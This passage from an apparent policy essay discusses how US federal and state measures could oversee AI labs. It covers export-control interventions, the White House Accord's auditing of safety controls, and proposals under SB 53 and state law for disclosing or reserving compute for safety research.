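The American executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government still has power over releases. Later in June, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. Such an intervention can delay a launch, but it doesn't establish in advance what safety work other labs must finish.

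Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord. Each company's own teams are supposed to make sure that safety controls work, while independent auditors assess the controls and a board committee oversees the results. Gan points out that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research and doesn't specify whether any should be taken from customers or capability research. The auditors could still check how the companies divide their compute if the companies agreed to show them the records.

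SB 53 offers a quicker route. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs include the compute disclosure in the frameworks the law already requires them to publish, so that misreporting would have legal consequences. They would later move the disclosure to financial reports or a dedicated regulation with stronger penalties. A lab could also add a minimum share of compute for safety to its framework, but it could revise the framework if the minimum became inconvenient.

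States could make the requirement harder to avoid. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states are free to exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees. Under such a law, California could require labs to publish their compute split, or reserve part of it for safety, without waiting for Congress. Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with AI legislation.
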